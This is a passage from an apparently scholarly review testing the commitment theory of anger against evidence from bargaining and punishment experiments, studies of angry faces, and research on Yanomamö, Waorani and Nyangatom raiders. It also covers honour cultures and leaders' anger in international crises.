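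*Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) reviews several earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Rankin found in 2003 that when responders in an ultimatum game could ask for a particular amount, proposers offered more to those who asked for more, and responders rejected offers more often than when they couldn't ask. Croson and colleagues found that responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher ones and were more likely to carry out the threat. In a public goods game that Masclet and colleagues ran, threats raised contributions, but less so with repetition. Ellingsen and Johannesson, by contrast, found that people kept their promises but not their threats. However, only five threats in their experiment were put to the test, and senders carried out one, which is far too few cases to establish a rate.

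The power to carry out a threat matters as well as the wish to. In *Hold-Up*, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen studied people who invest in a joint project and then risk losing the proceeds to a partner. Their theory predicted that an investor's readiness for revenge would protect her only if she controlled the proceeds, and their experiment supported this.

### Whether disappointment causes the anger

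In the threat experiment, second movers who had expected the first mover to share were more likely to punish a grab. This counts in favour of the frustration model, because a second mover who cares only about money, or about how evenly the players split it, should ignore what he had expected once the first mover has grabbed. But the intention to punish could also cause the expectation, since a second mover who intends to punish, and thinks the first mover knows it, will expect her to share. Once Dufwenberg and colleagues took account of people's plans, expectations no longer helped to predict who would punish.

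Experiments that change people's expectations directly are more informative. Battigalli's *Threats and Anger* (2025) lists studies in which responders rejected offers more often when experimenters had led them to expect better ones. It also cites a 1996 study by Pillutla and Murnighan in which anger predicted rejections better than perceived unfairness did. In *Frustration and Anger in the Ultimatum Game*, Aina, Battigalli and Gamba raised what the responder would get if the proposer did not make a greedy offer, so that a greedy offer would be more disappointing. Responders with high expectations punished more when they faced a real offer, but not when they stated their answers in advance. We would expect this difference if the anger comes from actually receiving the offer.

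Persson found in 2018 that unexpected losses upset people without making them more aggressive, which limits the model and suggests that people also need someone to blame. *Promises and Punishment* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) applies the same idea to broken promises, since a promise raises hopes as a believed threat does. The results are consistent with the model, so its mechanism probably isn't unique to threats.

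### Angry faces

If verbal threats are easy to fake, a first mover might look for a signal that is harder to fake. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014), in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, tested whether an angry face makes a threat more effective. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, the researchers told 870 people online that they would divide $1 with a responder in an ultimatum game. Each proposer first saw a written demand for either 50% or 70% of the money and a short film of a woman looking either angry or neutral.

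The angry face raised offers only when the responder demanded 70%. Reed and his co-authors reason that people already believe a threat to reject less than half, so anger doesn't make it more believable, but that few people would expect a responder to turn down 60% without some sign that she means it. They conclude that angry expressions are honest signals.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The woman was an actor posing on request, and she never had to decide whether to reject an offer. People did respond to her angry face, as the commitment theory requires, but this also means that someone faking anger can exploit that response. The expression also raised offers when the experimenters described the woman as a "typical responder" rather than the proposer's own partner. So proposers may have been learning what responders in general would tolerate, which would do little to help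 a person with an unusual temper. Where the face did work, it helped someone demand well over half, which is closer to the racketeer's temper than to righteous anger.

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) agree that the angry expression is a signal, but they think selection shaped its particular muscle movements for a function. They reject the common view that its form is arbitrary and could have been any pattern people can tell apart from other expressions. If the function were, for example, to make a person look more formidable, the face could intimidate people without indicating whether the angry person would accept a loss to punish them.

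Politicians may benefit from looking angry too, according to PoliSciData's *How Leaders' Anger Makes Threats More Credible*, though their armies and reputations could also make their threats credible.

### Picking out the people who will reject

If the theory is right, the people who look dangerous should be the ones who punish. *Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) tested this. In Tilburg, the researchers photographed and filmed 131 students before telling them that they would be responders in an ultimatum game. Proposers then divided €9, offering either €5 or €2. Of the 69 responders who were offered €2, 20 rejected it. In Amsterdam, strangers looked at pairs of these 69, one who had rejected the offer and one who had accepted it, and tried to pick the rejecter. They could earn €5 for each correct answer in four randomly chosen pairs.

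Observers who saw photographs chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who saw silent videos chose correctly 51.7% of the time, which is not distinguishable from guessing, even though some of the videos showed the responders acting out anger. The published version, *Predictably Angry* (2017), describes the photograph result as 10% better than random guessing, which sounds more impressive but is the same result, since 55% is a tenth more than 50%.

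Observers who saw photographs were more accurate, at 61.8%, when the rejecter was among the quarter of responders who got angriest at the low offer. But only seven rejecters were in that group, and webcams had captured the reactions of only 25 of the 69 responders. For the rest, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated anger largely from facial asymmetry, the one feature linked to anger among the 25. Observers also tended to pick asymmetrical faces as the rejecters, and rejecters did have more asymmetrical faces, so observers would have scored well on this group even if anger had nothing to do with it. Among the 25, the rejecters looked angrier than the accepters, but there were only six rejecters, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

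An observer who always picked the more asymmetrical face would have been right 69% of the time, and a small pilot study found a similar pattern. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tentatively suggest that asymmetry reflects developmental disturbances that also weaken impulse control. If so, observers were detecting a by-product of poor self-control, which needn't have evolved to deter anyone.

Other tests found less evidence that people can tell which responders are demanding. When responders decided in advance which offers they would reject, observers trying to identify the more demanding ones were right 50.5% of the time. In a study by Jaschke and colleagues, which van Leeuwen and colleagues discuss, proposers offered more to responders who looked trustworthy, but looking trustworthy was unrelated to the lowest offer a responder would accept. Dominant-looking responders would accept lower offers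 than others, and proposers didn't notice.

### Feigned anger

People also exaggerate their anger when it might help them. Andrade and Ho (2009), in *Gaming emotions in social interactions*, ran three experiments to measure the gap between what people felt and what they showed (*Angry negotiators get better*). Each proposer first divided $10 with an anonymous partner who had no say, which was meant to anger some of the partners. The partners then reported how angry they were, and the pair played an ultimatum game. Half of the partners learned that the proposer would see their latest report of anger before making an offer (ScienceBlog, *Consumer anger pays off*). These partners reported more anger than they had felt (van Dijk, 2018).

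It is easier to inflate a number on a form than to fake a facial expression, so the experiment may overstate how well people can fake anger in person. But Reed's actor could pose an angry expression without difficulty, and apparently so could the students in Tilburg. When they acted angry for the camera, face-reading software measured as much anger in those who later accepted the low offer as in those who later rejected it.

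Anger doesn't always help the person who shows it. In three experiments on ultimatum bargaining, Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) found that people take anger as a sign that a bargainer will hold out for more, but their response depends strongly on how the bargaining is set up. The risk that anger will backfire may discourage some bluffing. It would discourage bluffers more than avengers only if avengers' anger were less likely to backfire, and these experiments don't establish that.

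### Whether a real temper is visible enough

The photographs allow a rough comparison with the evolutionary models. If observers recognise a fraction d of the rejecters and guess about the rest, they choose correctly in d + (1 − d)/2 of the pairs, so an accuracy of 54.8% implies that d is just under 10%. In the deterrence game, a vengeful man must be recognised about 23% of the time to do as well as a mild one. In van Leeuwen's game he must be recognised 40% of the time, because he gives up €2 by rejecting and gains only €3 when a proposer treats him better.

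A proposer also probably would not act on what she saw. If she cares only about money, she should offer €5 instead of €2 when the chance of rejection is above 43%. In Tilburg, 29% of responders rejected the low offer. If a responder's photograph makes him look like the rejecter, and such judgements are right 54.8% of the time, the chance of rejection rises to about 33%, so she should still offer him €2. If she made perfect use of facial asymmetry, the chance for a responder with an asymmetric face would be about 48%, enough to change her offer, but the observers used asymmetry much less well than that.

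Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that detection should be imperfect wherever both types survive. Rejecters would die out if nobody could spot them, and accepters would die out if everybody could. But the two types do equally well only if rejecters get offers that are better by enough to make up for the money they turn down. At 55% accuracy the offers would not be enough, at least with these payoffs.

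Judging a stranger's temper from a neutral photograph is hard. Someone who has watched a man lose his temper over a card game knows much more about him than the observers in Amsterdam could. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite a model by Nowak and colleagues in which a little information about the offers a responder has accepted before is enough for fair offers to evolve. But a man who punishes to improve that record may be acting on calculation rather than temper. To separate the two, experimenters could ask people who know a responder well, but have never seen anyone treat him unfairly, whether he would reject a low offer. If they predicted his choices much better than strangers did, that would be good evidence that temper is visible even without a history of revenge.

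## Group experiments on who gains and loses from punishment

The commitment theory's third claim is that a temper everyone can see does not leave its owner worse off. Experiments with groups can test this, but most experimenters have measured only how the group does. The theory depends on how the punisher does, and a punisher can lose even when the group gains.

### One round of the game

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a public goods game with the same payoffs as Fudenberg and Pathak's. Four people get 20 tokens each, each token contributed gives every member 0.4 tokens, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the person punished.

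Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth, a free-rider, contributes nothing. One of the three then spends 5 tokens to punish her.

| | Punisher | Each other contributor | Free-rider | Group total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone contributes 20 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| One contributes nothing, no punishment | 24 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The same, but one member punishes her | 19 | 24 | 29 | 96 |
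| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The free rider gained 12 tokens by contributing nothing but lost 15 when she was punished, so she ended up 3 tokens worse off than if she had contributed fully. If she contributes fully from then on, each of the others gets 8 more tokens per round, so the punisher recovers the 5 tokens he spent after one round. The punishment took 20 tokens from the group in total, her 15 and his 5. Her contributions add 12 per round to the group's total, so the group comes out ahead in the second round.

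The two contributors who left the punishing to him also get the extra 8, and they stay 5 tokens ahead of him however long the game lasts. If one of them would have punished her anyway, he has wasted 5 tokens. If the groups change every round, he never gets his tokens back, because her later contributions go to other people.

### Punishing strangers

In an experiment published in 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter changed the groups so that nobody met the same person twice, which meant punishers could not build a reputation. Elster (2005) reports that contributions were large and rose over time when people could punish, and fell when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter called this "altruistic punishment" because the benefit went to whoever met the free-rider next.

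Price (2002) points out that such findings don't help explain how collective action evolved, because these punishers are unlikely to recover what they spend. One answer is selection between groups, which an earlier section discussed.

The experiments suggest that people yield when they expect punishment. In the example, a selfish member should contribute everything if she expects the others to spend more than 4 tokens in total on punishing her for contributing nothing. She needn't know which of them would punish her, whereas the commitment theory's second claim requires people to recognise a particular person's temper.

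Fehr and Gächter thought that anger drove the punishment. According to *Evidence of an Alternative Currency for Altruism in Laboratory-Based Experiments*, their participants reported more anger at cheats than at cooperators, but they were responding to imaginary versions of the game. People may be poor judges of how they would feel. *Do humans really punish altruistically* describes an experiment in which victims of unfair treatment punished the offender but witnesses didn't. The witnesses envied the offender's gains rather than feeling moral anger. A second experiment suggested that earlier evidence of punishment on other people's behalf arose because participants had mispredicted their own emotions.

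This conflicts with the finding by Crockett and her co-authors that observers often pay to punish. It is less of a problem for the public goods results, because every contributor there is a victim, and the free-rider in the example costs each of the others 8 tokens. Other experimenters have manipulated anger directly instead of asking about it. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* cites several studies in which making people angry led them to punish more often. It also cites one by Dickinson and Masclet in which people punished less in a public goods game if they had another way to vent.

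### Punishing people who contribute

Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds. Some students punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had. This antisocial punishment was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat, and in some cities it was about as heavy as the punishment of free-riders. The cities differed much less in how students treated free-riders.

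The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in half of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

In Boston, the extra 8.7 tokens per person were worth about 5.2 tokens a round to the average member. Each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total earnings by four, so the group gained overall if members spent less than about 1.3 tokens each per round on punishment. In Muscat, contributions didn't rise at all, so the tokens people spent on punishment and the tokens their targets lost were wasted. The option to punish made no significant difference to contributions in five of the 16 cities.

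Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is a likely cause of most antisocial punishment. People who had received more punishment in one round gave out more antisocial punishment in the next, and the pattern was strong in seven of the cities. They didn't know who had punished them, so they may have guessed. A free-rider seeking revenge has good reason to suspect the high contributors.

Spite is another possibility, since a punisher takes away three tokens for each one he spends. But by Hamilton's condition, a person who wants to get ahead of the rest of his group gains nothing here, because each token he spends leaves him one token worse off and the other three members one token worse off on average. This kind of spite benefits him only if he cares about beating one member in particular.

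Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Sixteen cities are too few to isolate the cause of this difference. Evidence that antisocial punishment harms cooperation also comes from comparing groups within the same city, where each extra point of average antisocial punishment went with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower.

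### Retaliation against punishers

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let free-riders respond to the people who had punished them, so they could aim their revenge better. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. In an earlier version of the paper, Nikiforakis (2004) reports that cooperation declined whether group membership stayed the same or changed, and that people squandered their tokens in confrontations.

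These results are good evidence that the prospect of revenge deters people, but here it deters the people who would have enforced cooperation. A free-rider benefits if others expect her to hit back, much as the racketeer benefits from his violent temper, and the rest of the group is worse off. Again, cooperators only had to know that someone might retaliate, not who was vengeful.

Groups that play for longer have more time to recover what they lose in early fights. But Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when people can use it in more ways, including to retaliate.

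### Many versions of one game

The effect of punishment evidently depends on the details of the game, but researchers have usually varied only one or two of them at a time. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 at once in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They changed the group size (2 to 20 people), the number of rounds (1 to 30), whether players knew when the game would end, and the return on contributions. People could contribute any amount in some versions and only all or nothing in others. In some versions, their money started in the shared fund, and they had to take it out to keep it. The researchers also varied whether players could chat, see each other's earnings, learn who had punished them, or reward each other, along with the cost and strength of punishments and rewards.

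The researchers ran each version with and without punishment. The first wave covered 320 conditions, with one game in each. To check the patterns from the first wave, the second covered 40 more conditions, with 8 to 12 games in each. Altogether, 7,100 people took part online and made 147,618 decisions.

Alsobay and colleagues measured a group's efficiency on a scale where 0 is what it would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone contributed fully, without any punishment or reward. In the four-person example, those totals are 80 and 128 tokens. A group with one free-rider scores 0.75, but this drops to 0.33 in the round when one member spends 5 tokens punishing her.

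| Change when people could punish | First wave | Second wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average contribution | 73% to 80% | 74% to 82% |
| Average efficiency | 0.71 to 0.63 | 0.72 to 0.68 |
| Largest fall in efficiency | 0.78 to 0.44 | 0.72 to 0.40 |
| Largest rise in efficiency | 0.56 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.81 |

People thus contributed more when they could punish, but on average punishment destroyed more than the extra contributions produced. The average loss was smaller in the second wave, and its statistical significance was borderline. In the first wave, the largest effects were a 44% fall and a 43% rise. These figures come from 20 clusters of similar conditions, because a single game in each condition provided too little data. In the second wave, the largest rise was 29%.

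The extremes probably overstate how much the effect varies, because the largest and smallest of 20 noisy estimates are usually further from the average than the true effects are. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between versions account for a little over a third of the variation in their results, and sampling error for the rest. Still, a statistical model trained on the first wave explained about half of the variation in efficiency in the second. The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. Neither group's average forecast was much better than guessing the same figure every time, and no individual predicted better than the model.

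Alsobay and colleagues tested which features mattered by scrambling the values of one feature at a time and measuring how much the model's prediction error rose. The error rose by 60% when they scrambled whether players could communicate, and by 18% when they scrambled whether players' money started in the fund. The next most important features were, in order, whether players had to contribute all or nothing, the number of rounds (11.5%), whether players could see each other's earnings, and whether they could give rewards (4.6%).

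Communication and rewards consistently made punishment work better. The effects of the other features depended on each other. Longer games helped only if people could chat. Starting with the money in the fund helped when people could contribute any amount but did harm when they had to contribute all or nothing. Surprisingly, the damage a punishment did relative to its price hardly affected the model's predictions, though Alsobay and colleagues allow that the model may have fit quirks of the first wave instead of a general pattern.

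Communication may help groups agree on what deserves punishment and who should carry it out. It also lets people threaten each other beforehand, which most public goods games don't allow. Alsobay and colleagues haven't separated threats from other messages, and players also used the chat in unexpected ways. In one game, which the researchers excluded, 15 players agreed to spend all their coins on rewarding each other and earned far more than they would have from full cooperation.

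The 60% figure may also overstate the importance of communication. The model predicts a group's efficiency with punishment partly from its efficiency without it, and in the first wave that baseline came from a single game. Groups that can talk tend to cooperate better with or without punishment. If one game is a poor guide to how well a group would do without punishment, some of that general benefit will appear in the model as an improvement in how punishment works.

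### What punishers earn

Efficiency measures how well a group does as a whole, and punishers may earn more or less than its other members. Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) looked at individual earnings in *Winners Don't Punish*. They had 104 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. A player could cooperate by paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 (or 3, in another version), or cheat by taking 1 unit from the partner. In some sessions, players could also punish by paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

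With punishment available, the share of cooperative choices rose from 21% to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. Average earnings didn't change significantly in either version. The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in the first version none of the five highest earners ever punished. The highest earners usually responded to cheating by cheating in return.

Punishing took up a player's turn in this game, so someone who punished a cheat ended the round 2 units worse off than if he had cheated back. He lost 1 unit by punishing and gave up the 1 he could have taken. A pair played three more rounds on average. If punishment turned lasting mutual cheating into lasting cooperation, the punisher would gain 3 units in the first version and 6 in the second. To make up for the 2 units lost, punishment would have to succeed at least two thirds of the time in the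 first version and one third in the second, and more often if cheating back sometimes restored cooperation too. Dreber and colleagues report that punishment typically failed to restore cooperation, while cheating back sometimes succeeded.

People who tended to respond to cheating with punishment also earned less, so bad luck with partners probably doesn't fully explain punishers' lower earnings. But people chose for themselves whether to punish, and those who did may also have played worse in other ways.

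*When Punishment Pays* argues that the result follows from the design. With only two players, someone who stops cooperating hurts only the cheat, so he has little need for a separate way to punish her. He does need one in a larger group. If a contributor in the four-person example withdrew his 20 tokens in protest, each of the other three would lose 8, including the two who had done nothing wrong.

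This is a good reason not to apply the result to groups. But many of the quarrels the commitment theory is meant to explain are between two people, and later work with pairs supports the result. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, matched strong players with weak ones, because people in real life differ in how much harm they can do. Cheats were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made a cheat more likely to cheat again and retaliate.

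Dreber and colleagues suggest that punishment may have evolved to make others submit rather than cooperate. In their experiment, punishers also had no chance to offset the cost of punishing by being feared in advance, because players changed partners after each interaction and a new partner knew nothing about a player's past.

### Reputation as repayment

Outside the laboratory, a punisher might recover his losses through people who saw or heard about what he did. In 2016, the psychologist Jillian Jordan and her colleagues proposed that people who punish on behalf of others show that they are trustworthy. If so, the punisher in the example, who spends 5 tokens, gains overall when someone who watched later trusts him with a deal worth more than that.

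Like a fierce look, this signal is reliable only if people who would fake it lose more by sending it. That might be true if trustworthy people expect longer relationships than cheats do, because they would then have more to gain from discouraging bad behaviour. The signal would also help with a problem from the bargaining models, where people who can choose their partners avoid anyone with a temper. They might make an exception for someone who gets angry only at people who cheat others.

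But being trusted is different from being feared. People seek out a partner they trust, and they avoid provoking a man with a temper, whether or not they trust him. So if punishment signals trustworthiness, that supports the idea that punishers get something back, but not the idea that anger evolved to deter. Signaling also doesn't readily explain antisocial punishment, since punishing generous people seems unlikely to make someone look reliable. In an anonymous game, the signal brings no reward, so supporters of this account have to treat punishment there as a misfire, as supporters of the deterrence account do.

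*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* models the reputation for retaliating on which the commitment theory depends. People in the model can give up some of their payoff to find out whether someone has recently retaliated, and retaliation can then benefit the retaliator by deterring others. Retaliation in the model is separate from any decision to cooperate, whereas public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas combine the two. However, a calculating person could build a reputation for retaliating without being angry.

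### Anonymous punishers and shared benefits

In the deterrence game, a second mover whose temper makes the first mover share keeps the whole $10 it brings him. In a public goods game, a temper that makes a free-rider contribute brings 8 tokens to every other member of the group, but only its owner pays when he punishes. If the commitment theory is right, we should therefore expect punishers in a public goods game to do worse than the members they protect. That result would not show that a temper is unprofitable in a private quarrel.

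Anonymity makes the test even harsher. When players can't tell who punished whom, as in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, they can't take special care not to offend the punisher. They are like first movers who can't tell vengeful men from mild ones, so the punisher's temper protects him no better than it protects anyone else in his group. A player who can't speak before the others contribute also can't single himself out with a threat.

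Alsobay and colleagues removed both restrictions in some of their games, letting players chat and see who had punished them. They don't single out the identifiability of punishers as an important feature or one with consistent effects. But that result concerns the group's earnings, and a known punisher could gain at the others' expense without changing the total. Their data are public, so researchers could check whether people attacked known punishers less, or rewarded them more, than equally punitive players whose identity stayed hidden.

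## Evidence from feuds, honour cultures and other animals

Unlike punishers in anonymous games, avengers in a feud are known to others. Among the Yanomamö of southern Venezuela and northern Brazil, a man who kills performs a purification ritual, and most neighbouring villages learn his name and his victim's. If being ready to take revenge benefits people anywhere, it should do so in feuds.

### Yanomamö killers

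*Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population*, a 1988 paper by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, compared 137 living men who had taken part in a killing with 243 who hadn't. The men came from 12 villages in a region where Chagnon had recorded wars over 23 years. The killers averaged 4.91 children and 1.63 wives, compared with 1.59 and 0.63 for the other men.

Killers were also much older, and older men have had more time to marry and have children. The table divides both groups by Chagnon's estimates of their ages.

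| Age | Killers | Their children | Their wives | Other men | Their children | Their wives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–24 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 78 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.57 | 0.93 | 58 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 2.83 | 1.14 | 61 | 2.02 | 0.97 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 6.99 | 2.09 | 46 | 4.19 | 1.17 |

If the other men had the same mix of ages as the killers, they would have averaged about 3.0 children. Age therefore accounts for a little over two fifths of the gap, and the killers still have about 60% more children after this adjustment. Age may also explain some of the remaining gap, because the oldest group has no upper age limit and contains most of the killers.

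The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objects that killers are more likely to be headmen, and headmen usually have more wives and children. All the headmen in Chagnon's study had killed. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* replies that taking headmen out of the comparison would introduce another bias. Whether they should be taken out depends on how men become headmen. If killing helps a man become one, the extra wives are part of what he gains by killing, but if well-connected men are simply more likely to become both headmen and killers, the wives aren't a benefit of killing. Chagnon found that the three largest descent groups contained 49.4% of the population and 48.9% of the killers, which is some evidence against the second possibility.

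A harder problem is that Chagnon counted only living men. Suppose the men who died trying to become killers left no children. The killers' age-adjusted advantage would then disappear if about 38% of all the men who tried had died trying, over and above the losses among peaceful men. That share is high but not absurd, since violence caused about 30% of deaths among adult men in the region.

Chagnon doubts that the toll was so high, because few victims of recent killings seem to have been killers themselves. Of 15 recent victims, four were female, and nine of the eleven males were under 30. But a man who dies on his first raid never becomes a killer, so if many men died this way, we would expect many young victims who had killed nobody. Chagnon didn't have these victims' histories, and some may have been killed at home by raiders rather than while raiding.

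Even a firm link between killing and having more children would not show that vengefulness is an advantage. Most killings happened on revenge raids, but the raiders usually shot the first man they met. Men who kept dropping out of raids got a reputation for cowardice, and other men pursued their wives, so some raiders may have been more worried about their neighbours than angry with the enemy. About 60% of the killers had taken part in only one killing. Killers also took some of their extra wives by force, which is closer to using anger for extortion than to a victim's anger. *History Explanation and War among the Yanomami* (2015) rejects the whole account of war as driven by competition for women and status among a people untouched by the outside world. *Singing to the Plants* (2009) quotes a Yanomamö critic who accuses Chagnon of inventing the Yanomamö's fierceness to become famous.

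Chagnon's figures give little support to the idea that killing deters attacks on a killer's family. If it did, killers should have lost fewer close relatives to violence than other men, but they lost about as many. Chagnon suggests that a killer's reputation protects all his kin in the village, including those who never killed, but not kin who live elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it also means that the man who takes the risk shares the protection with those who don't, like a punisher in a public goods game.

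Chagnon's best evidence for deterrence is a single story. In January 1965, raiders killed the headman of a village of about 75 people. His demoralised followers did not retaliate for about a year. They took refuge with neighbours who openly seduced their women and seized several, predicting correctly that the men would do nothing. The group recovered its independence only after a series of revenge raids. On the eve of each raid, the women drank some of the headman's ashes to bring the men to *hushuwo*, which Chagnon translates as "anger verging on violence". Ten years later they still had ashes left and were still raiding. Students in Maastricht mostly got over an insulting offer in ten minutes, so it seems that anger lasts for a decade only if a custom keeps reviving it. In that case the custom explains much of what the commitment theory attributes to the emotion.

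### Waorani raiders

Beckerman and colleagues (2009) looked for the same advantage among the Waorani of eastern Ecuador, who numbered about 500 when they first had peaceful contact with outsiders in 1958. Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl* reports that the researchers interviewed 95 men in 23 settlements, including any man old enough to have known warfare, and collected genealogies and raiding histories. More aggressive men had no more wives or children than milder men, and their wives and children didn't live longer. Fewer of their children survived to reproductive age.

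The researchers suggest that Yanomamö wars had peaceful interludes in which a warrior could marry and raise children, while Waorani wars had none. Waorani men sometimes started killing again over something that happened in their grandparents' time. Beckerman thinks the Waorani were well on the way to wiping themselves out. If this is right, whether a temper benefits the person who has it depends on how long the other side keeps retaliating, which the deterrence game leaves out.

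The Waorani result has weaknesses too. *Waorani Warfare*, SAR's account of the team's 2011 seminar, mentions that two of the 95 warriors killed far more people than anyone else, so they may have strongly influenced the result. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, these two men took part in or prompted the vast majority of the raids before others killed them in revenge. The team also measured aggressiveness only by the number of raids a man went on, and left out raids on outsiders. Those raids were perhaps 20 to 25% of the total and were especially dangerous because outsiders usually had guns.

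The two studies may not conflict, because Chagnon compared men who had killed with men who hadn't, while Beckerman's team compared men who raided often with men who raided less. Killing one enemy might raise a man's standing at an acceptable risk, but leading many raids is more likely to get him killed.

Results from other societies don't settle the matter. In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham studied 120 Nyangatom men, herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan. Among the 91 younger men, those who went on more raids had no more wives or children. Among the 29 elders, the 11 whom other elders remembered as prolific raiders had more of both. To marry, a Nyangatom man's side must give at least 30 cattle, and a young raider usually has to hand captured animals to older relatives, though he can make a claim on those relatives years later.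 So raiding seems to help men marry and have children by bringing in cattle, and a man who raided only for cattle would do as well as one who raided for revenge. The study also omits raiders who died young, and people may remember successful men as greater raiders than they were.

Glowacki and Wrangham also mention a study of the Ache of Paraguay in which killers' children were more likely to survive. Like the Waorani study, it did not separate killings within the group from killings of outsiders.

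### Weak law and stealable wealth

Chagnon describes a young Yanomamö man who discovered in 1987 that there were police in the territorial capital, where missionaries had sent him for training. He went to the governor and urged him to send law and police to his people so that they could stop fighting wars of revenge. Many of the man's relatives had died violently and had taken revenge in turn, and he wanted nothing to do with raiding.

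His request makes sense in the deterrence game. Suppose that, with probability s, the police take back everything a first mover has grabbed. If s is above 59%, a selfish first mover shares with everyone, and a temper gives no extra protection. If s is lower, or there are no police, a man known to hit back can still do better than a mild one.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen used this reasoning to explain "honour cultures", in which a man must answer an insult with violence or lose standing. They argued that such cultures develop where the law is weak and wealth is easy to steal. Herds are easier to steal than crops in a field, so herders need a reputation for ferocity more than farmers do. In their account, herders from the fringes of Britain brought these habits to the American South, where the habits persisted after herding declined.

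Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues (1996), in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, tested whether the habits of an honour culture survive among white male students at the University of Michigan. An accomplice bumped into each student in a corridor and called him an "asshole". Northerners tended to look amused and southerners angry. In a second experiment, southerners' cortisol, a stress hormone, rose 79% after the insult, compared with 42% in southerners who weren't insulted. Northerners' cortisol rose 30% to 40% whether or not they were insulted. Southerners' testosterone also rose more if they were insulted.

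In a third experiment, a very large accomplice walked towards the student down a passage too narrow for both. Southerners gave way at about nine feet if nobody had insulted them, but at about three feet if someone had. The insult made little difference to northerners. Insulted southerners also thought a witness would consider them less manly.

These experiments show that insults affect some men more than others, and that the men affected care what onlookers think. No one had to give up much to retaliate, so the results don't show whether southerners would retaliate if it meant a serious loss. The difference also may not come from herding. Southerners were more courteous than northerners when they weren't insulted. Dufwenberg and colleagues' model of frustration implies that people who expect courtesy will be angrier when they don't get it, and this alone could produce the pattern.

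The herding explanation also depends on victims knowing who robbed them. Nyangatom raiders often steal poorly guarded animals when they think nobody will see them, and a herder's temper can't deter a thief who expects to stay unknown. Where law is weak and wealth is easy to move, men can also gain by stealing as well as by resisting theft, so a violent culture there might owe more to raiding than to deterrence.

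Honour codes can be more rigid than personal anger. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes many societies with blood revenge in which a victim's family may retaliate in kind even if the killing was an accident or in self-defence. This is hard to explain if anger is a form of bargaining, because on that view accidents shouldn't make people angry. It fits a commitment to punish, because a family that accepted the excuse would encourage enemies to disguise killings as accidents. But it could equally come from treating families, not individuals, as the parties who owe each other for a death.

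### Leaders' anger in international crises

States have no police above them either, so their leaders face the herder's problem too. In the doctoral dissertation *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, Yoon (2024) points out that neither a country's power nor its type of government explains why Iraq ignored American threats over Kuwait in 1990, believed them in 1994 and ignored them again in 2003. Yoon argues that targets of threats look for anger in what leaders say.

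To test whether anger makes threats more effective, Yoon collected public statements that leaders made in crises between 1946 and 1996, and coded by hand how threatening and how angry each one was. Threats did more to help a state win a crisis when its leader had expressed more anger. But leaders may get angriest over the things they would fight for anyway, in which case the other side may be responding to the stakes rather than the tone.

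Yoon's randomised survey experiments avoid that worry. People who read angry statements by a foreign leader thought he was more willing to use force, partly because he seemed less sensitive to the losses fighting would bring. This is the mechanism the commitment theory proposes. But the respondents weren't governments and had nothing to lose by misjudging him.

A further experiment found that a leader's anger makes the public at home more worried about the country's reputation. Backing down would then be more embarrassing, so the leader has a reason to follow through even if he was only acting. An angry speech can therefore bind him in the way Schelling described, by staking his reputation. This also gives bluffers some reason not to fake anger, which the laboratory studies of angry faces could not identify. Yoon's evidence concerns whether opponents believe angry threats and give in to them.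 It doesn't show whether angrier leaders carry out more of their threats, which matters for whether opponents are right to believe them.

### Punishment games in small societies

Most of the experiments in earlier sections used students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, took similar games to 15 populations, including foragers, herders and farmers. One was the ultimatum game. Another tested third-party punishment, in which someone pays to punish an offender who hasn't harmed him. One player divided a sum of money with a second. An observer, who started with half as much money as that sum, could give up a fifth of his own to take three times as much from the divider.

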